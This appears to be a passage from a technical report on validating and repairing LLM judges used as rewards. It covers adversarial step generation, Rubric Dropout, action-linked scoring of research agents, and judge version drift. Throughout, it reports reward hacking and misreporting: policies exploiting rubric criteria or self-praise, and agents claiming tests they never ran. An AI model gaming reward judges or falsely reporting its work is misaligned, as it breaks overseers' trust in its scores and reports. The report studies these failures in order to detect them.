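| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator does best when it writes wrong steps that the judge accepts, so its mistakes become harder to spot as the judge improves. A program compares each new step with the original to decide whether it is really wrong. The new step must be similar in length and meaning but not identical, and the program then checks things like algebra, numbers and units. Half of the judge's training examples are sound steps, and the other half come from the current generator and earlier versions of it, so that the judge can still spot older mistakes.

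In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

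Juneja and colleagues used the trained judge to guide four larger models as they solved problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy over the best existing process reward model, but their results for the individual benchmarks average 2.3. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on olympiad problems but fell by almost a point on problems like those used in training. This pattern fits the method's aim of helping with unfamiliar mistakes. The judge also agreed best with human labels on a set of real solution steps.

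The judge still missed some faults, especially theorems used where their conditions do not hold. In one case, it accepted a test for alternating series on a series whose signs do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues think the generator was too weak to produce such mistakes, so the judge was trained on few of them. Enlarging the generator improved results more than enlarging the judge did.

One of the published successes may be a false alarm. In a chemistry problem, the judge flagged a solution for failing to convert centimetres to metres. But the pressures given in the solution are about right in pascals, so whoever calculated them must have made the conversion without writing it down.

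As a training reward, the judge raised a 12-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on one maths benchmark to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward came only from the final answer. But the run with the judge also rewarded correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge can withstand optimisation when its scores are the only reward. The reward also added up the scores for all steps, which could encourage the policy to write extra steps.

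The game leaves out some of the weaknesses that matter most in training. The generator has to write a wrong step close in length to a correct one, so it would never produce the empty but harmless opening remark that earned a perfect reward in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. The generator also changes steps without removing any, so it would not teach a judge of bridge advice to notice a missing weight limit. And the method needs a program that can check whether a step is wrong. A program could check the bridge arithmetic, but not whether the town may accept a risk of deaths.

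### Varying the criteria during training

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, changes the reward rather than the judge. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria from the score. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared. The judge still marks every criterion, so the method requires no extra calls. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

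Dropout makes the reward for exploiting a criterion less reliable, although the average incentive remains. Suppose two answers are each 4 points better than the group's average. One gains all 4 points from a single criterion, perhaps by opening with a tidy summary, and the other gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by 4 points half the time and by nothing otherwise, while the second leads by 1 to 3 points about 88% of the time. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from the broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

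The table gives the reference judge's average score, as a percentage, late in training.

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most cases, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The gains in medicine are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one run. The researchers repeated training only for the 4B policy with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, which is where the 3-point gain comes from, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B policy in science are harder to attribute to chance.

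Even there, dropout only slowed the decline. The 8B policy's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The peaks were similar, so stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a far better policy than continuing with dropout. However, a developer needs a reference measure to know when to stop, and dropout may be useful when checks are infrequent.

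Removing too many criteria also does harm. With 60% dropout, the 8B policy's medical score was slightly lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Many rubrics also contain repeated criteria. One medical rubric about a childhood elbow injury has three criteria on how the injury becomes rarer with age. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain was for the 4B medical policy, and in the earlier pair of runs for that policy, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

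Varying the criteria also can't correct a rubric that omits something important or a judge that misapplies all its criteria in the same way.

### Crediting only claims tied to actions

An agent can claim to have tested an idea when it hasn't. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to score research agents that gives no credit for such a claim by itself. Suppose the bridge adviser could run structural simulations, and it predicts that a weight limit will cut the risk of collapse to 0.5%. The method would work as follows.

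1. A program converts the agent's log into steps. Each step contains an action, its result and any notes the agent wrote.
2. The judge reads five steps at a time and picks out statements, such as the prediction, and actions, such as running a simulation. It must quote the log for each one. A program discards any item whose quotation does not match the log exactly.
3. The judge answers closed questions, such as whether this simulation tests that prediction. It answers each question three times independently, and the majority decides.
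4. A program links the statements to the actions and calculates the scores, without asking the judge for an overall opinion.

If the adviser never ran the simulation, its prediction stays untested and earns nothing, however well it is written. Most of the scores use the same formula:

score = opportunities taken ÷ opportunities offered

For example, each experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, the agent did this for 30 of 62 experiments. Of its 59 checks, 33 changed the status of something it had stated, for instance by contradicting a prediction. The score for experiments is the average of these two shares, which is 0.52. A measure with fewer than five opportunities does not count towards the average.

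The reward hacking score uses a different formula, 1 ÷ (1 + number of instances), so a single instance halves it. Shi and colleagues compared this measure with a benchmark's own audits of 90 runs. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had judged to be cheating and, by my calculation from the published counts, 12 or 13 of the 79 runs they had cleared.

The auditors had looked only for test questions in the training data and for banned models, so some of these extra flags may be correct.

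When the same judge scored a record twice, the median difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 with a different judge. The averages for the separate scores vary more.

| Score | Same judge, twice | Different judge | Different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for beliefs | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Experiments | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Revising contradicted ideas | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
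| No reward hacking | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the typical difference between two agent models on the same task. Changing the judge moved the evidence score about as much as changing the agent did. The comparison is rough, because the figures for a different judge come from at most 12 chip-design records and the others come from a different benchmark. But it suggests that developers should not compare evidence scores from different judges.

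A link to an action does not guarantee that the agent interpreted the result correctly. In two of the benchmarks, only 16% and 29% of the results that agents described as improvements beat the agent's previous best. The score for experiments still credits an agent that reads a result and draws the wrong conclusion, unless the agent later withdraws that conclusion.

The method also depends on what the log contains. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments on one benchmark, but its logs there left out its reasoning, so the score is weak evidence of how well it reasoned. Pure argument is harder still to judge this way, because a trace that discusses whether the town may accept a 0.5% risk of deaths may contain no experiment to link to its claims. A tester could still use exact quotations and closed questions, for example by asking the judge to quote the reply to an objection. But a matching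 quotation proves only that the trace contains those words, not that the reply is good.

A typical run needed 652 calls to the judge, which is too many for a training reward. The agents also didn't know how they would be scored. Shi and colleagues have defences against agents that write empty predictions or admit errors without fixing them, but they have not yet tested these defences by training an agent to raise its scores.

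### Keeping some artefacts unseen

A repaired judge will usually do better on the faults that prompted the repair. To find out whether it has improved more generally, the tester needs artefacts that weren't used in the repair. The simplest arrangement is a development set, which the developer can study and train on, and a final test set withheld from the developer.

Newly discovered failures should go only into the development set. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 final test items right, and an optimisation test then finds 20 traces that it misjudges. If the tester adds those 20 to the final set, the judge's score becomes 80 out of 120, or 67%. A repair that fixes only those 20 raises the score to 83%, although the judge is no better on the original 100. In the development set, the tester can use the same traces to check that later changes don't bring the old failure back.

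The tester should divide the sets by source problem, so that copies of one trace never appear in both. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that trained judges were less accurate on new answers to unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10 percentage points. New versions of the bridge problem with different costs would therefore be a weaker test than a decision about a hospital or a dam.

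Once a developer has used a final set to choose among several repairs, the tester needs new items to confirm the score of the chosen repair.

### Optimising against the repaired judge

The tester then has to repeat the optimisation test with a fresh copy of the original policy. Rescoring the answers from the earlier test is quicker, but it shows only whether the judge still overrates those answers. A judge that now rejects self-praise may still overrate invented rules, and optimising a new policy against it can reveal this.

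The reference measure also has to be kept separate from the data used to repair the judge, or the new judge may learn the reference's mistakes. If the reference's verdicts did help train the judge, the tester needs a different reference for the new test.

Both the old judge and the new one need several runs, since chance differences like the one between the two 4B dropout runs could make a useless repair look successful. The tester should also train for at least as long as before, because a repair may only delay the decline.

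### Revalidating after every change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and rubric that was tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) examines the effect of replacing the model. It compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on sets of answers with human labels.

After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a significant improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. None of the MiniMax upgrades did. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. The newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four releases.

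Two versions of a judge aren't necessarily interchangeable just because a test finds no significant difference between them. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on as many as 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. A policy could then exploit weaknesses in the new judge that the old one didn't have.

Replacing a judge can also disrupt a system that uses a fixed cut-off. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompt and cut-off the same. The new judge gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced, compared with about 70% if the selection had been random.

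Changing a judge's prompt can change its scores even when the model stays the same. To simulate an unannounced change in scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) told a judge to be strict and to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. A developer who saw only the falling scores might conclude that the system being judged had got worse. Rescoring a fixed set of old traces would show that the judge had changed, because the quality of those traces can't have changed.

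A judge can also become less accurate even when it hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge can lose agreement with people as users' cases change, and treats revising the prompt as regular maintenance. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones in all nine main comparisons. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points. The tester should therefore add traces from each new policy, even if the judge hasn't changed.

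Running every test after every small edit would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to rescore a fixed set of matched pairs and harmless edits after any change, and to repeat the final and optimisation tests before using the changed judge as a reward. The fixed set should include sound traces, to reveal any rise in false alarms. The developer should also save the judge's raw replies. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and without the raw replies nobody could tell how often this happened.
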